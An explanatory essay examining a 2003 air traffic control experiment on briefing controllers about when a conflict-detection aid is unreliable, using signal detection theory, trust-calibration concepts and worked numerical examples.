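# Does telling operators when automation is reliable make them report more and question less?

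## How conflict detection is scored and what operators can be told about a tool

Contextual reliability information is what designers or instructors tell an operator about when an automated tool is more or less likely to be right. Training that provides it before the work begins is called situation-specific training. The argument for it is that software that flags danger is often very good in ordinary conditions and much worse in a few recognisable ones, so an operator who knows these conditions can check the tool when it is less reliable.

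In *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, Masalonis (2003) gave air traffic controllers a short briefing of this kind. The briefed controllers trusted the tool less where it was weak, as intended. They also reported more conflicts, both real and false, and said more often that they accepted the tool's judgements without question. Their overall performance did not differ from that of controllers who had no briefing. Judging whether that side effect is a mistake or a sensible use of a good tool requires knowing what controllers do and scoring their yes-or-no judgements in a way that separates skill from readiness to say yes.

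### Finding conflicts, with and without software

A conflict is a predicted loss of the required separation between two aircraft. For aircraft flying between airports under radar, the usual minimum is 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. According to SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection* (2025), an article on an aviation safety reference site, controllers first look for aircraft at the same level. They then discard pairs that plainly cannot meet, such as two aircraft far apart on the same route at the same speed, and work out how close the remaining pairs will come.

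That last step is arithmetic under time pressure. In SKYbrary's example, one aircraft is 100 miles from a crossing point and flying at 400 knots, so it arrives in 15 minutes. A second aircraft is 20 miles farther from the crossing point but flies 60 knots faster, so it gains a mile every minute. When the first aircraft reaches the crossing point, the gap is 5 miles, exactly the minimum, and still shrinking, so the controller has to act. Climbing and descending aircraft are harder to assess because their ground speed changes and the controller must check each level they pass through. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) lists projecting complex trajectories and detecting rare, unexpected events among controllers' weak points.

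A conflict-detection aid projects aircraft paths in the controller's place. Celio, Walker and McFarland (2000), in *User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) Benefits During Free Flight Phase 1*, describe an American example, URET, which uses flight plans, radar tracks, aircraft performance data and forecasts of wind and temperature to predict each flight's path. It adjusts those paths as it receives observed speeds and climb rates, compares them continuously, and alerts the controller up to 20 minutes before a predicted conflict.

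The aid's weakness is that its predictions depend heavily on the flight plan. Nöhren, Ohneiser and Joy (2025) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Algorithm and Conflict Area Visualization for Air Traffic Controllers* that a conventional conflict prediction is obsolete as soon as an aircraft leaves its planned path. This happens when a pilot turns to avoid a thunderstorm, and the software keeps checking the old route for conflicts unless the controller enters the new one. It also happens under Free Flight, a 1990s concept that gives pilots more responsibility for choosing their own routes and keeping their distance from other traffic.

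Bilimoria, Paglione and Lee (2004), in *Performance Analysis of a Conflict Probe Utilizing Only State Vector Information*, give an idea of how much flight plans improve conflict detection. They took nearly eight hours of recorded traffic from the Indianapolis control centre, shifted the tracks in time to create 546 conflicts, and ran a simple program that used only each aircraft's position and velocity. The program missed many conflicts and raised many false alerts even when predicting less than five minutes ahead, and the lack of flight plans accounted for a substantial portion of the errors. They add that an aid that normally uses flight plans may have to fall back on this cruder method while an aircraft is temporarily off its plan.

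An instructor can therefore say in advance where the aid will do badly, though not which alert will be wrong. A briefing that advises controllers to rely on their own judgement in those conditions can easily overlook that their judgement is also at its weakest there. SKYbrary lists weather avoidance and free routing among the things that make controllers miss conflicts, since the familiar crossing points no longer apply and aircraft behave less predictably.

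### Separating skill from readiness to report

A controller's judgment of a pair of aircraft has four possible outcomes. Reporting a real conflict is a hit, and failing to report one is a miss. Reporting a safe pair as a conflict is a false alarm, and not reporting it is a correct rejection. Two rates summarize these outcomes. The hit rate H is the share of real conflicts that the controller reports, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of safe pairs that the controller reports as conflicts.

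Signal detection theory treats each judgement as a comparison between the evidence and a cut-off, called the decision criterion. For a controller, the evidence might be how tight a crossing looks. Pairs in conflict look tighter on average than safe pairs, but the two groups overlap, so some safe pairs look tighter than some conflicts. The controller reports a conflict whenever the evidence exceeds the criterion. Lowering the criterion produces more hits but also more false alarms. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the only way to get more hits with fewer false alarms is to reduce the overlap between the groups, which requires better sensitivity.

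The standard formulas recover both quantities from H and F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the neutral point where the two curves cross. A negative c means a bias towards yes, a positive c means a bias towards no, and zero means no bias.

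Take two invented operators who each judge 100 conflicts and 100 safe pairs.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80 | 90 |
| Misses | 20 | 10 |
| False alarms | 20 | 34 |
| Correct rejections | 80 | 66 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.68 | 1.69 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | −0.43 |
| Correct judgements out of 200 | 160 | 156 |

B reports conflicts more readily than A but is no better at detecting them. B's ten extra hits come with fourteen extra false alarms, and d′ is the same apart from rounding, so B would seem the better controller only to someone who looked at the hits alone. If A performed like B after a briefing, that would be a bias shift, a change in the criterion without a change in sensitivity. The percentage of correct judgements would fall only from 80 to 78, so a finding that "overall performance did not differ" is compatible with a real change in how people work.

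Many papers report a third measure, β, which expresses the cut-off as a ratio of likelihoods. At the point where the operator switches from no to yes, β is how likely that much evidence is if the pair is in conflict, divided by how likely it is if the pair is safe. Its logarithm is ½[z(F)² − z(H)²], which factorises into the two quantities above:

ln β = c · d′

For Operator A, ln β is 0 and β is 1, so A reports a conflict whenever the evidence is more likely to come from a conflict than from a safe pair. For Operator B, ln β is about −0.74 and β is about 0.48, so B reports a conflict even when the evidence is about half as likely to come from a conflict as from a safe pair. Because β depends on both d′ and c, two operators with the same c can have different β. Stanislaw and Todorov report that many researchers prefer c, and this is one reason.

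The distinction between sensitivity and criterion matters because fixing a problem with one does not fix a problem with the other. Factory inspectors tend to find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that the usual cause is a changed criterion, so remedies for declining sensitivity would fail. Their closest parallel to a briefing is instructing a jury on the meaning of reasonable doubt, which changes how willing jurors are to convict but not how well they can tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. Instructions given before a task can therefore change the criterion without changing sensitivity.

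Being quick to report a conflict can be reasonable. Loft, Bolland and colleagues (2007), in *Modelling the Human Air Traffic Controller, Part 1*, showed experts and trainees pairs of converging aircraft that would pass between 0 and 20 miles apart, and asked whether they would intervene to keep each pair 5 miles apart. The experts intervened more. Loft and colleagues could reproduce the difference by assuming that experts allow for more uncertainty in aircraft speed. If so, experts intervene more because they have a better sense of how wrong a projection can be. Similarly, an alert from a good tool is evidence of a conflict, so a controller who then needs less evidence from the radar picture before reporting one may be reasoning well.

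The formulas assume that the evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. Researchers cannot test this with yes-or-no answers, and Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-spread assumption particularly suspect. If the spreads differ, a change in criterion alone will appear partly as a change in d′. The formulas also fail when someone catches every conflict, because z(1) is infinite, and this is likely when each participant sees only a handful. A common correction adds half a hit to the count and one to the number of conflicts, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 0.95. With so few conflicts, one more miss changes the result noticeably, and a null result for sensitivity is weak evidence that sensitivity stayed the same.

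The phrase "false alarm rate" causes confusion in this literature because it has two meanings. In signal detection theory, it means the share of safe pairs that someone flags. Engineers who test conflict-detection aids often mean the share of alerts that are false, which Bilimoria and colleagues call the "false alert rate". The two rates differ greatly when conflicts are rare. An aid that flags 5% of 990 safe pairs and catches nine of ten conflicts produces about 50 false alerts and 9 true ones. About 85% of its alerts are false, although its false alarm rate in the signal detection sense (F) is only 0.05.

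Studies also differ in what counts as a "yes", and a "lower criterion" has no meaning until that is defined. For a controller, "yes" means that a conflict is present. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies d′ and c to overseers who check AI recommendations, and counts rejecting a flawed recommendation as a hit. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same formulas for language models, and counts acting when one should as a hit. When a tool gives a false alert, a controller with a low criterion for reporting conflicts will go along with it, while an overseer with a low criterion for rejecting recommendations will overrule it.

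### Trust and what people do with it

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve the person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust calibration is how closely that attitude matches what the tool can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the tool's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it.

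Lee and See use two further terms for what average calibration misses. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function of the tool, or the moment and the situation. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time in normal traffic and 65% of the time when aircraft leave their plans, and that the two kinds of traffic are equally common. A controller who expects the aid to be right 80% of the time in both is calibrated on average, but trusts it too little in normal traffic and too much when aircraft leave their plans. Situation-specific training is meant to correct this, and it should raise trust in normal traffic as well as lower it in the other kind.

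Operators' trust in a tool can change without their behaviour changing. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust a tool but lack the time to engage it, or find it more trouble than it is worth. Researchers therefore measure behaviour separately, usually with the distinction between compliance and reliance that Meyer (2004) set out in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance is acting when the tool alerts, and reliance is refraining from action when it is silent. (Lee and See use "reliance" more loosely, for any dependence on automation.) *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* recommends these terms because they describe observable behaviour and imply nothing about its psychological cause.

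Compliance and reliance can change separately because a tool's false alerts and misses affect them differently. Frequent false alerts make people doubt the alerts and comply with them less (the "cry wolf" effect), while frequent misses make people less willing to rely on the tool when it is silent. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*, found the expected drop in compliance when they made a cockpit alert more prone to false alarms. Driving results fit this pattern less neatly. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants ignored warnings from a system with many false alarms whether its reliability was high or low.

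Compliance and reliance also fit the signal detection scheme. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) measured each participant's criterion without an aid, then after a red cue and after a green one. Compliance is the shift from the unaided criterion after a red cue, and reliance is the shift after a green cue. Separating the two is useful because a criterion averaged over all trials can hide that a person says yes more readily after an alert and less readily after silence.

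Automation bias refers to errors that people make by following a tool's output instead of looking for evidence themselves. A controller makes such an error by moving an aircraft because of a false alert, or by missing a conflict because no alert came. Unquestioning acceptance is broader. It means adopting the tool's judgement without checking it against the raw data, which for a controller are the positions, levels and speeds on the display. It doesn't require an error, so someone who accepts a hundred correct alerts without checking them has shown unquestioning acceptance each time but no automation bias. A rise in unquestioning acceptance is therefore harmful only if the tool is wrong often enough, or checking takes little enough effort, for the checks to have been worthwhile.

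### Four kinds of reliability information

The least operators can be told is that the tool makes mistakes. Wickens and Colcombe told their student pilots that the automation might miss some conflicts and raise false alarms. Such a warning may make people more careful, but it gives them no reason to be more careful at one moment than another, so any drop in trust would apply equally at all times.

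An overall accuracy figure is more exact but can still mislead. Wickens and Colcombe tested two settings of their alert, each on 46 conflicts and 34 safe passes. Both were right 60 times out of 80, so a pilot told the overall accuracy would have heard "75%" for either one. The neutral setting missed 10 conflicts and raised 10 false alarms, while the more sensitive setting missed 4 and raised 16. With the neutral setting, silence was correct 71% of the time and an alert 78%. With the more sensitive setting, silence was correct 82% of the time and an alert 72%. A pilot needs these separate figures to decide whether to trust silence or an alert, and can't work them out from the overall accuracy.

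If each alert shows a confidence level, the operator can see which alerts are less certain and no longer has to remember when the tool is weak. Wickens and Colcombe built a version of their alert with an intermediate level, an amber border or a spoken "traffic traffic", for aircraft passing close to the 3-mile limit. The display that Nöhren and colleagues designed for controllers runs many simulations of each encounter and colours it red if more than 90% of them end in a conflict, orange between 40% and 90%, and green below that. But the colour reflects only the kinds of uncertainty that the designers included, which here are wind, aircraft speed and the pilot's delay in responding. If an aircraft leaves its route for some other reason, the display could still show high confidence in a wrong prediction. If the software misses a conflict altogether, the operator sees no alert and so no confidence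 level.

Contextual reliability information, the kind that Masalonis gave, describes the situations in which the tool fails. It can cover causes that the software does not model, and it takes a few minutes of training. But the operator must notice that the situation has arisen, remember the briefing, and decide how much less to trust the tool and in which direction, since "less reliable when aircraft leave their flight plans" could mean more misses, more false alerts or both. Unlike the other kinds of reliability information, it also implies that the tool is good the rest of the time, which may be most of the working day.

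## The 2003 air traffic control experiment

Masalonis, then at the Catholic University of America, wanted to know whether a little training could prevent misplaced trust in a tool whose reliability varies predictably with the situation, and the poorer performance that may follow.

Air traffic controllers looked for conflicts in a real-time simulation with the help of a conflict-detection aid. The aid was very reliable in normal traffic but less reliable in Free Flight scenarios, where certain aircraft left their flight plans. Before the experiment, one group received a small amount of training that warned them the aid would do worse in those scenarios. The other group did not receive this warning.

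Only some of the aircraft in those scenarios were off their plans, so a briefed controller still had to work out which of the aid's outputs to doubt.

Masalonis published the experiment as a five-page conference paper. Its abstract gives the direction of each result but not the sample size, hit rate, false-alarm rate or wording of the questions about acceptance. The numbers in the examples below are therefore invented unless a source is cited.

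### What Free Flight changes

Under conventional control, pilots fly the routes and levels that controllers clear them for, and controllers keep the aircraft apart. *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) describes plans, known as Free Flight, for controllers and pilots to share these decisions. Pilots would choose their own heading, altitude and speed in real time and take primary responsibility for staying clear of nearby aircraft. Controllers would manage the overall flow and step in only if the separation between two aircraft fell below a set value. A technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) called Free Flight a major change that could let the same airspace carry more aircraft if the control system changed to keep them safe.

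Free Flight makes a conflict-detection aid more necessary but less dependable. In *Air Traffic Controller Trust in a Conflict Probe during Free Flight*, Metzger, Parasuraman, Masalonis and colleagues (1998) expected traffic to become complex enough to require better automated detection, but pointed out that pilots might resolve their own conflicts or create new ones. If a pilot resolves a conflict that the aid has already flagged, the alert turns out to be false. If a pilot creates one by leaving the planned route, the aid may flag it late or not at all.

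It matters which of these errors is more common, because a controller who accepts false alerts will report too many conflicts, while one who trusts the aid when it misses a conflict will report too few. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), an FAA report on the conflict-detection aid in American control centres, gives some reason to expect mostly false alerts. In one engineering test, analysts left out flights that were well off their routes because including them would mainly have added invalid alerts. In another, the aid flagged almost every conflict, although it flagged some of them late. However, these tests used recorded traffic under conventional control, and the aid in Masalonis's simulation may have erred differently.

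### Trust and overall performance

As Masalonis had predicted, trust in the aid was lower in Free Flight for the briefed controllers. This could mean that they trusted it less in Free Flight than in normal traffic, or less in Free Flight than the unbriefed controllers did. The first reading reflects better on the training, because it matches the specificity that Lee and See describe. On the second reading, the briefed controllers might have trusted the aid less in normal traffic too.

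The trust ratings were subjective, and a briefing can easily change them. Someone who has just heard that an aid will do badly in certain traffic has a reason to rate it lower there, whether or not they treat its alerts differently. The result also shows only the direction in which trust changed. Trust can fall in the right situation but fall too far, for instance if the aid is still better than the controller when aircraft leave their plans.

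The two groups did not differ in overall performance, which is disappointing because the training was meant to prevent the harm that misplaced trust can do. However, this is weak evidence that the training had no effect. The briefed controllers could have done better in Free Flight and worse in normal traffic, and an overall score would not show it. Equal scores also do not mean that the groups were equally safe, because missing a conflict and moving an aircraft unnecessarily have very different consequences.

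### More reports of real and false conflicts

The briefed controllers were more likely both to detect real conflicts and to mistake safe pairs for conflicts, which Masalonis calls "perceived" conflicts. Masalonis describes this rise in both hits and false alarms as a bias shift.

Some of the extra false alarms may not have been mistakes in practice. Under the usual definition, two aircraft at the same level are in conflict if they pass 4.9 nautical miles apart and safe if they pass 5.1 miles apart. Rein and colleagues note that many controllers would probably keep an eye on a pair just outside the limit. In *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, Masalonis and Parasuraman (2003) reanalysed two studies of conflict detection with a method designed for such cases. It can treat a pair as partly a conflict, depending on how close the aircraft come, so reporting a near-conflict counts as only partly a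 false alarm. A yes-or-no count treats reports of pairs 5.1 and 20 miles apart as the same error. If the briefed controllers' extra reports were mostly of pairs just outside the limit, the briefing made them cautious in a way few supervisors would object to.

It is also hard to decide which safe pairs count as correct rejections, because a controller's screen shows many pairs of aircraft that are nowhere near each other. Rein and colleagues consider air traffic control a clear case of a task in which correct rejections are hard to define. One of their engineering tests counted every pair that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet at the same moment, and the other used 30 miles and 5,000 feet.

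The number of safe pairs the analyst counts affects whether a change looks like a pure bias shift. Operators A and B from the previous section had practically identical sensitivity. Suppose the analyst adds 900 distant pairs, which both operators correctly ignore, to the original 100 safe pairs. The false-alarm rates drop from 0.20 and 0.34 to 0.020 and 0.034, and d′ becomes 2.90 for A and 3.11 for B. B now looks more sensitive as well as readier to report, although neither operator has behaved differently. The difference in criterion remains (c is 0.61 for A and 0.27 for B), so Masalonis's finding that briefed controllers were readier to report is better supported than any claim that their sensitivity stayed exactly the same.

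The briefed controllers may have demanded less evidence from the radar picture before reporting a conflict, but the same pattern can arise when a controller's own standard of evidence hasn't changed. Suppose an aid flags 95 of 100 conflicts and 30 of 100 safe pairs, and that a controller working alone would behave like Operator A, with a criterion of 0. If the controller adopts the aid's answer for a random half of the pairs and judges the other half alone, the expected totals are 87.5 hits and 25 false alarms. The criterion calculated from those totals is −0.24. This looks like a bias shift, with a small gain in sensitivity (from 1.68 to 1.82) because this aid is better than the controller.

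So the rise in reports and the rise in unquestioning acceptance may be one change that Masalonis measured in two ways. A controller who demands less evidence will report more safe pairs everywhere, including where the aid gives no alert, whereas a controller who adopts the aid's answers will add false alarms only where the aid has raised a false alert. Calculating hit and false-alarm rates separately for pairs with and without an alert, in each kind of traffic, would distinguish the two explanations.

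### Accepting the aid's judgements

The briefed controllers were also generally more likely to accept the aid's judgements without question. This finding comes from a new experimental scale on which participants reported how they had used the available information.

People's reports of how much they check can differ from how much they actually check. A controller may glance at two altitudes in under a second and not remember it as a check. The briefing could also have changed the answers without changing the checking, because someone who knows when the aid is reliable has an acceptable reason for not checking it and may admit this more freely. Recordings of eye movements or response times to alerts would have been a useful comparison. The scale was new, so its scores had not yet been shown to match what people do.

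Masalonis adds that accepting the aid's judgements was generally appropriate. This follows from the aid's high reliability in normal traffic, where most checks would only have confirmed its judgements. But if the briefed controllers also accepted more in Free Flight, the briefing failed at its main purpose, because that was the traffic it had warned them about, even though acceptance was appropriate on average.

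### How trust could fall while acceptance rose

The simplest explanation is that trust fell in Free Flight and acceptance rose in normal traffic. A controller could reasonably respond to the briefing by checking more in Free Flight and less in normal traffic. These invented figures show the share of the aid's judgements that controllers accept without checking in each kind of traffic, assuming the two are equally common.

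| | Normal traffic | Free Flight | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbriefed | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Briefed | 85% | 40% | 62.5% |

In this example, acceptance rises overall even though it falls where the aid is weak, which is what the training should achieve. The abstract does not report acceptance separately for the two kinds of traffic, so we cannot tell from it whether the real pattern was similar.

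If acceptance rose in Free Flight as well, the most likely reason is that controllers had no better alternative. Free Flight traffic is hard to judge by eye, so a controller can believe that the aid has become worse and still think it the best guide available. Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, similarly describe how workload can make people's use of a tool differ from their trust in it. People may leave a tool they trust unused in quiet periods, to stay alert or avoid boredom, and use it in demanding ones as long as it seems accurate enough.

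A third possibility is that the briefing raised acceptance partly by keeping errors from lowering controllers' trust in the aid. Woroch and colleagues also note, citing earlier work by Masalonis and Parasuraman, that trust in automation is hard to build and easy to lose. An unbriefed controller who sees the aid fail on an aircraft that has left its route may conclude that the aid is generally poor, whereas a briefed controller can explain the failure without doubting the aid in normal traffic. If so, I would expect the effect to grow as errors accumulate over a long session, which a study could test by tracking acceptance from one scenario to the next.

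### The missing link between trust and acceptance

Masalonis found that the unbriefed controllers' trust in the aid was related to unquestioning acceptance of its judgements, but found no such relationship among the briefed controllers.

The briefing may have given controllers a rule to use instead of their general impression of the aid. Unbriefed controllers have little else to go on, so those who trust the aid more will check it less. Briefed controllers can decide by looking at the traffic, accepting the aid's output in normal conditions and checking it when aircraft depart from their plans. Two briefed controllers with quite different feelings about the aid could then behave in much the same way.

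The results could have simpler statistical explanations. The relationship between trust and acceptance could be equally strong in both groups and still be significant in only one. With 12 people in each group, for example, a correlation of 0.60 would pass the usual 5% test and a correlation of 0.50 would not, but that difference is too small to support a theory. Correlations also shrink when the members of a group are alike, so the briefing may have weakened the correlation by bringing everyone's trust to about the same level. And if a briefed controller had high trust in one kind of traffic and low trust in the other, a single score for general acceptance might match neither.

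Trust questionnaires are an easy way to evaluate such training, but if the link really does disappear, they would give some idea of who is accepting the aid's judgements unchecked only in an unbriefed group. An instructor who saw trust fall in Free Flight after a briefing would conclude that the warning had worked, and would have no sign that people were questioning the aid less overall.

Nine years later, Rein and colleagues, including Masalonis, are optimistic about training. They argue that when operators know how reliable an aid is and under what conditions, its errors should do less harm and its correct judgements more good. In support, they cite a 2003 companion paper by Masalonis and Parasuraman on how an aid's reliability in particular situations affects controllers' trust in it and use of it. They do not cite the training experiment or discuss its side effects. Only that experiment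 supports the full combination, in which a briefing lowers trust in one situation while raising both reports and unquestioning acceptance.

### A conflict that controllers detected better by hand

Masalonis compared briefed with unbriefed controllers, all of whom had the aid, whereas Metzger and Parasuraman compared working with an aid to working by hand. Their participants were experienced controllers at full performance level, meaning fully qualified, and again worked in simulated Free Flight.

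In Metzger and Parasuraman's first experiment, a reliable aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers detected one particular conflict better without it. Because this result concerns a single conflict, it can't be used to estimate how often imperfect aids cause misses, but it does show that experienced people can do worse with an aid. They probably search less thoroughly when software is searching too, which saves effort nearly all the time but makes them more likely to miss a conflict that the software gets wrong.

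This makes Masalonis's remark about appropriate acceptance less reassuring. Accepting an aid's judgements can be right in general but wrong for the conflict that matters most, which is the one contextual reliability information is meant to help with. It is hard to say whether Masalonis's briefed controllers would have been more likely to catch that conflict. If they needed less evidence before reporting a conflict, they would have been more likely to report this one once they looked at it. But they would have been less likely to look if they also didn't question the aid when it flagged nothing.

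The kind of error an aid makes affects how much it helps controllers. Rein and colleagues combined 12 studies of people working with imperfect automation, and only one, by Rovira and Parasuraman (2010), concerned air traffic control. It tested certified controllers with two imperfect aids. One missed a third of the conflicts but never raised a false alert, and the controllers did about as well with it as without it (a difference of 0.07 standard deviations). The other caught every conflict, but a quarter of its alerts were false, and the controllers did 0.49 standard deviations better with it than without it. Two comparisons from one study are limited evidence, but the pattern makes sense because controllers can check the pair of aircraft flagged by a false alert, whereas they get no prompt when the aid misses a conflict.

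Rein and colleagues also warn that most of the 12 studies used people who were not experts in the task. Experienced controllers already detect conflicts well, so even an aid that is right 80% or 90% of the time might do them more harm than good. A warning about Free Flight is more useful to them if it specifies the kind of error to expect. If the aid tends to raise false alerts in Free Flight, controllers should check its alerts before acting on them. If it tends to miss conflicts, they need to search the traffic themselves when it gives no alert.

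## When a lower criterion is the right response: a worked example

Whether the briefed controllers were wrong to report more conflicts depends on how much weight they should have given an alert, which we can calculate from the aid's hit and false-alarm rates.

Robinson and Sorkin proposed the contingent-criterion model in 1985. In this model, the aid answers first, and the operator then judges the same case with a lower criterion after an alert and a higher one after silence. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe the model as the most common account of how people use aids that answer yes or no. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, used signal detection theory to analyse people who work alongside an automated alarm on flight decks, in power-plant control rooms and in automated factories.

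### How far an alert should move the criterion

The calculation is easiest in odds. If one pair of aircraft in five is in conflict, the odds of a conflict are 1 to 4, or 0.25. An alert multiplies those odds by H/F, which is how many times more likely the aid is to flag a conflict than a safe pair. Silence multiplies them by (1 − H)/(1 − F).

odds after an alert = prior odds × H/F

odds after silence = prior odds × (1 − H)/(1 − F)

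The operator then looks at the radar picture, which multiplies the odds again by the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more likely that picture is for a conflict than for a safe pair. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the operator should report a conflict whenever the final odds exceed 1. The best cut-off for the likelihood ratio, β, is therefore 1 divided by the odds before looking, and the criterion is c = ln β / d′, from the formula given earlier.

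A hypothetical operator has a d′ of 1.5 and works where 20% of aircraft pairs are in conflict. The aid has H = 0.9 and F = 0.1 in normal traffic, but degrades to H = 0.6 and F = 0.3 when aircraft leave their flight plans. In normal traffic, an alert multiplies the odds of a conflict by 9, from 0.25 to 2.25, so before the operator looks, the pair is more than twice as likely to be in conflict as to be safe. The best β is therefore 1/2.25, or 0.44, and the best c is −0.54.

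| | Odds of a conflict before looking | Best criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Good aid, alert | 2.25 | −0.54 |
| Good aid, silence | 0.028 | 2.39 |
| Degraded aid, alert | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Degraded aid, silence | 0.14 | 1.30 |

With no aid, the operator should lean towards no, because most pairs are safe. After an alert from the good aid, they should lean towards yes and report pairs they would otherwise let pass. The alert doesn't make them better at telling safe pairs from unsafe ones, and some of the extra reports will be false, but leaning towards yes is still the most accurate response.

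When an operator learns that the aid has degraded, their criterion after an alert should rise from −0.54 to 0.46, because only a third of the degraded aid's alerts are true. Their criterion after silence should fall from 2.39 to 1.30, because silence is now weaker evidence of safety. To cover both changes, a briefing has to tell controllers to be sceptical of alerts and to look harder for conflicts when the aid is silent.

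A single criterion calculated from all the operator's answers hides this. For an operator who follows the table exactly, the pooled c is 0.41 with the good aid and 0.85 with the degraded one. From those two figures alone, a researcher would conclude that the operator had become more reluctant to report conflicts, and would miss that the operator had become readier to report one after silence. The pooled figures describe the operator and the aid together, so the pooled d′ also falls, from 2.62 to 1.63, although the operator's own d′ stays at 1.5.

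The calculation assumes that the controller and the aid make errors independently. Among real conflicts, for example, the ones the aid misses must look no different on the radar from the ones it catches. This is doubtful in Free Flight, where an aircraft that leaves its route may mislead both the controller and the aid. If the same cases mislead both, their agreement is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

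### What knowing the aid's weak spots is worth

Suppose the two kinds of traffic are equally common. The percentages below show how often each of five ways of working leads to the right answer.

| | Normal traffic | Degraded aid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the aid | 84.9% | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| Always agree with the aid | 90.0% | 68.0% | 79.0% |
| Agree in normal traffic, ignore it otherwise | 90.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |
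| Combine, knowing only the aid's average hit and false-alarm rates | 91.8% | 85.0% | 88.4% |
| Combine, knowing its rates in each kind of traffic | 92.9% | 85.9% | 89.4% |

The last two rows differ by one percentage point, which is the value of contextual reliability information to someone who already uses the aid perfectly. An experiment would need a great many judgements to detect so small a difference, so a successful briefing might well lead to a finding of no difference in overall performance, like the one in 2003.

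The information is much more useful to someone who would otherwise always agree with the aid. If a briefing leads that person to ignore the aid when it is weak, their accuracy rises from 79.0% to 87.4%. But someone who had already been weighing the aid's answers against the radar picture would drop from 88.4% to 87.4% by following the same rule, even though their trust would now follow the aid's reliability more closely. Matching trust to reliability only helps if the person keeps using their own evidence too.

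The briefing also changes how many conflicts an ideal operator reports. In normal traffic, knowing that the aid is good raises the operator's hit rate from 70% to 82% and their false-alarm rate from 2.8% to 4.2%. Masalonis found the same pattern, and here it is an improvement. In Free Flight, where the aid is degraded, the hit rate falls from 52% to 48% and the false-alarm rate from 6.9% to 4.8%. Averaged over the two kinds of traffic, hits still rise but false alarms fall slightly. So if false alarms rose over a whole session, as the 2003 abstract seems to imply, this version of the ideal does not fully explain the increase. The controllers may have become readier to accept alerts in normal traffic without becoming sceptical enough in Free Flight. Or they may have been using the aid too little to begin with, a possibility that later research on aided judgement supports.

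All these strategies except always agreeing require the operator to look at the radar picture at least some of the time, and looking takes effort. Among 1,000 pairs in normal traffic, the good aid is silent about 740, of which 20 are conflicts. An ideal operator who checks all 740 finds one of the 20 conflicts and adds, on average, 0.6 of a false alarm, so checking them is barely useful. Checking the 260 alerts is more useful because it removes 47 of the 80 false ones, though it also rejects 18 real conflicts. With the degraded aid, checking the alerts prevents 167 errors per 1,000 pairs. On these figures, accepting the aid's judgment without checking leads to almost no extra errors when a good aid is silent, some when it alerts, and many when a degraded aid alerts.

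The example assumes that d′ is 1.5 in both kinds of traffic, but controllers find conflicts harder to judge when aircraft leave familiar routes. If d′ drops to 1.0 away from those routes, the operator is right 81% of the time alone and 82% with the best use of the degraded aid, compared with 80% for someone who answers no to every pair. Controllers can learn from a briefing when to stop depending on the aid, but not how to judge these conflicts well without it.

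### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

So far a miss and a false alarm have counted as equally bad, which few controllers would accept. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the best β is divided by k and every criterion in the first table falls by ln k / d′. For k = 5, each criterion falls by 1.07, so the best c becomes −1.61 after the good aid gives an alert and 1.32 after it stays silent.

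If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the ideal operator accepts 75% of the good aid's alerts. If a miss is five times as bad, they accept 93%, and an observer who saw them accept so many false alerts might well suspect automation bias.

Weighting misses more heavily also changes which checks are worth making. If a false alarm counts as 1 point and a miss as 5, checking the good aid's alerts now reduces the total penalty by only about 7 points per 1,000 pairs, because the operator so rarely rejects one. Checking the pairs the aid did not flag reduces it by about 15. The operator finds 6 of the 20 missed conflicts this way and adds 14 false alarms. The unflagged pairs now deserve more attention than the alerts, whereas the alerts deserved more when both errors counted equally.

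After silence from the good aid, a pair is 36 times more likely to be safe than in conflict. The operator should therefore lean towards yes after silence only if a miss is more than 36 times as bad as a false alarm. Even in air traffic control, a miss may not be that bad, because a conflict that the aid misses 15 minutes ahead can still be caught before it becomes a collision. Rein and colleagues describe a second system on American controllers' screens, Conflict Alert, which uses only current speed and heading and gives two or three minutes' warning. The controller may also notice the conflict in the meantime. The harm from a miss, and therefore the best criterion, depends on how late the miss occurs.

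Designers usually account for the cost of misses themselves, by setting the aid to alert on weak evidence. Wickens and Colcombe tested a neutral setting and a more sensitive one. With the neutral setting, an alert multiplied the odds of a conflict by 2.7 and silence divided them by about 3. With the more sensitive setting, an alert multiplied the odds by only 1.9, but silence divided them by about 6. A pilot should therefore be more sceptical of the sensitive setting's alerts and rely more on its silence.

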